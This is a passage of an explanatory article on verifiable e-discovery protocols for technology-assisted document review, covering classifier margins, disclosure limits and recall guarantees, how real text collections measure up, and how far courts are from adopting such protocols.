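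When no classifier is perfect, Bhandari and Shan allow up to L documents to be on the wrong side of the boundary or closer to it than the margin permits. The limit on disclosure becomes

(2 + 2L)(γ + 1)/(3γ − 1)

and recall is at least 1 − L/R, where R is now the number of responsive documents in the whole collection.

| Margin | Smallest angle to the boundary | Most non-responsive documents exposed if L = 0 | If L = 10 |
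|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30° | 6 | 66 |
| 0.4 | 24° | 14 | 154 |
| 0.35 | 20° | 54 | 594 |

With 200 responsive documents, L = 10 guarantees 95% recall, the same as the error-tolerant protocol at k = 1. But the L = 10 guarantee is certain and covers the whole collection instead of one batch.

But L counts every exception in the collection, so it may be large. In the running example of a million documents, 10,000 of them responsive, suppose only 1% of all documents are misclassified or too close to the boundary. Then L is 10,000, and the guaranteed recall is zero. To guarantee 95% recall, L must be at most 500, or one document in 2,000. At a margin of 0.5, Alice might then have to expose about 3,000 non-responsive documents.

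The calculation is also difficult. For each document Alice called non-responsive, Trent has to check whether an acceptable classifier could label it responsive. In the running example, that means about 990,000 training runs. When a perfect classifier exists, Trent can do each check efficiently with a support vector machine. When none exists, he has to find the boundary with the fewest errors, which computer scientists believe is intractable with many coordinates. Bhandari and Shan assume he has a tool for this.

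### Paying for mistakes one at a time

Bhandari and Shan's basic protocol gives Bob everything after one wrong label. In their gentler version, Alice corrects the label and Trent runs the protocol again, repeating until Bob finds nothing wrong. If one run exposes at most k non-responsive documents, where k is now the limit from the previous section, then each mistake Bob catches adds at most k more.

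They put the total at k times the number of mistakes. That leaves out the final run, in which he finds none, so the safer figure is

k × (mistakes caught + 1)

If a perfect boundary exists with a margin of 0.5 and her reviewers make 20 mistakes, Alice would expose at most 6 × 21 = 126 non-responsive documents. If they missed 2,000 of 10,000 responsive documents, the limit would be about 12,000, compared with all 990,000 under the basic protocol. The actual number would probably be lower, because one run can reveal several mistakes and Trent can use the documents Bob has already checked to rule out more boundaries.

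This treats honest reviewers more fairly but weakens the deterrent against lying, since Alice's only penalty for a lie is disclosing a few extra documents. She gains nothing by lying if Bob reads carefully, because the protocol continues until he has everything the guarantee covers, but she may gain if he overlooks something. The process could also be slow, as 2,000 mistakes could take up to 2,000 rounds to correct.

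### Do real collections have such margins?

Bhandari and Shan give proofs but no experiments, so they don't show how often a collection of business documents has a margin above 1/3. Older work on text classification suggests that such margins may be rare. In *A Statistical Learning Model of Text Classification for Support Vector Machines*, Joachims (2001) modeled documents by counting how often they use groups of words that indicate one category or the other. From these counts he derived a minimum margin that some boundary must achieve if every document fits the model.

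His formula measures margins in word counts. Dividing by the length of a document's arrow converts them to the scale that Bhandari and Shan use. The table gives the converted margins for the three categories he modeled, assuming that no document repeats a word. Repeated words would make the guaranteed margins smaller.

| Category | Words in a typical document | Guaranteed margin, at most |
|---|---|---|
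| Reuters news stories about company earnings | about 152 | 0.19 |
| University web pages about courses | about 277 | 0.12 |
| Medical abstracts about pathology | about 209 | 0.03 |

None of these reaches 1/3. They are minimums, so an actual collection could do better. But the model also leaves out noise, and one ambiguous document is enough to reduce the margin of a whole collection.

A margin of 1/3 is demanding. Cosine similarity measures how alike two documents are, from 0 if they share no words to 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. For a margin of γ, documents with the same label must on average be more alike than documents with different labels by at least 2γ². The minimum difference is 0.22 for a margin of 1/3 and 0.5 for a margin of 0.5. Joachims prints four news stories about corporate acquisitions that share only words like "the" and "of". A request for documents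 about prices could easily cover emails that different, while many emails outside the request would come from the same people and mention the same products.

The parties could measure the similarities in a labeled sample before choosing a protocol. They could not determine the margin from the request alone because, as Joachims points out, the margin of a new task is observable only once labeled examples exist. They would also disagree about what margin to assume. Alice would argue for a large one because it reduces the disclosure. If the true margin were smaller than assumed, Trent would rule out the correct boundary along with the far-fetched ones, and Alice could hide responsive documents that he would never send to Bob.

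Representing the documents differently might give wider margins. Dong and colleagues suggest using language models to turn each document into numbers that capture more of its meaning than word counts do, but they left this for later work. Bhandari and Shan caution that the boundaries may then be curved, or that the agreed family may contain no classifier that fits.

Generative AI review is even harder. If the family of classifiers consists of every prompt a lawyer could write, then for any non-responsive document, such as a lunch invitation, some prompt describes Alice's responsive documents and that one as well. A sufficiently capable model would follow that prompt, so every non-responsive document would be critical and Bob would have to see them all. The protocols could limit the disclosure only if the parties first agreed on a much narrower set of prompts.

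### How far courts are from using them

No court appears to have used either protocol, and the experiment on the two Enron requests is apparently still the only test on real documents. Hartline and colleagues, who include two designers of the error-tolerant protocol, mention this work only as background in their 2026 article on criminal cases. Their simulations illustrate a weakness of the error-tolerant protocol. When relevant documents form two unlike groups, the best straight boundary may capture only one of them. The whole second group could then count as unavoidable error, which would lower the guaranteed recall.

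In June 2025, the court in the passenger-assault litigation against Uber ordered something similar to the exchange between Alice and Bob. Uber, the requesting party, wanted posts from the plaintiffs' social media accounts. JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases* explains that the court let Uber review samples of the account activity, learn which items the plaintiffs' lawyers had called responsive, and negotiate over the ones it disputed. The court acknowledged that the producing party traditionally decides for itself what is responsive. The process needed no trusted third party, coordinates or assumption about boundaries, but it did not guarantee recall.

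A producing party has little reason to volunteer for more than that. According to Paul, Weiss' *Federal E-Discovery* (2026), the court in *Schulte* applied no heightened scrutiny to the AI review, and LinkedIn did not have to disclose even its elusion estimate. Either protocol would have required LinkedIn to give all its documents to Trent and let the plaintiffs read some of the non-responsive ones.

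Parties could use the sampling rule without the rest of the protocol. Suppose a review ranks 10,000 non-responsive documents by score and the court allows the requesting party to see about 300. A simple random sample would include only about 15 of the 500 documents closest to the cut-off, where disagreements about the request are most likely. If each document's chance of selection were instead c divided by its rank, capped at 1, with c = 47, the sample would include about 158 of them. The parties could still estimate elusion by weighting each sampled document by one divided by its chance of selection. The producing party would have to fix the ranking before it knew how the sample would work, because otherwise it could move a damaging document to the bottom.
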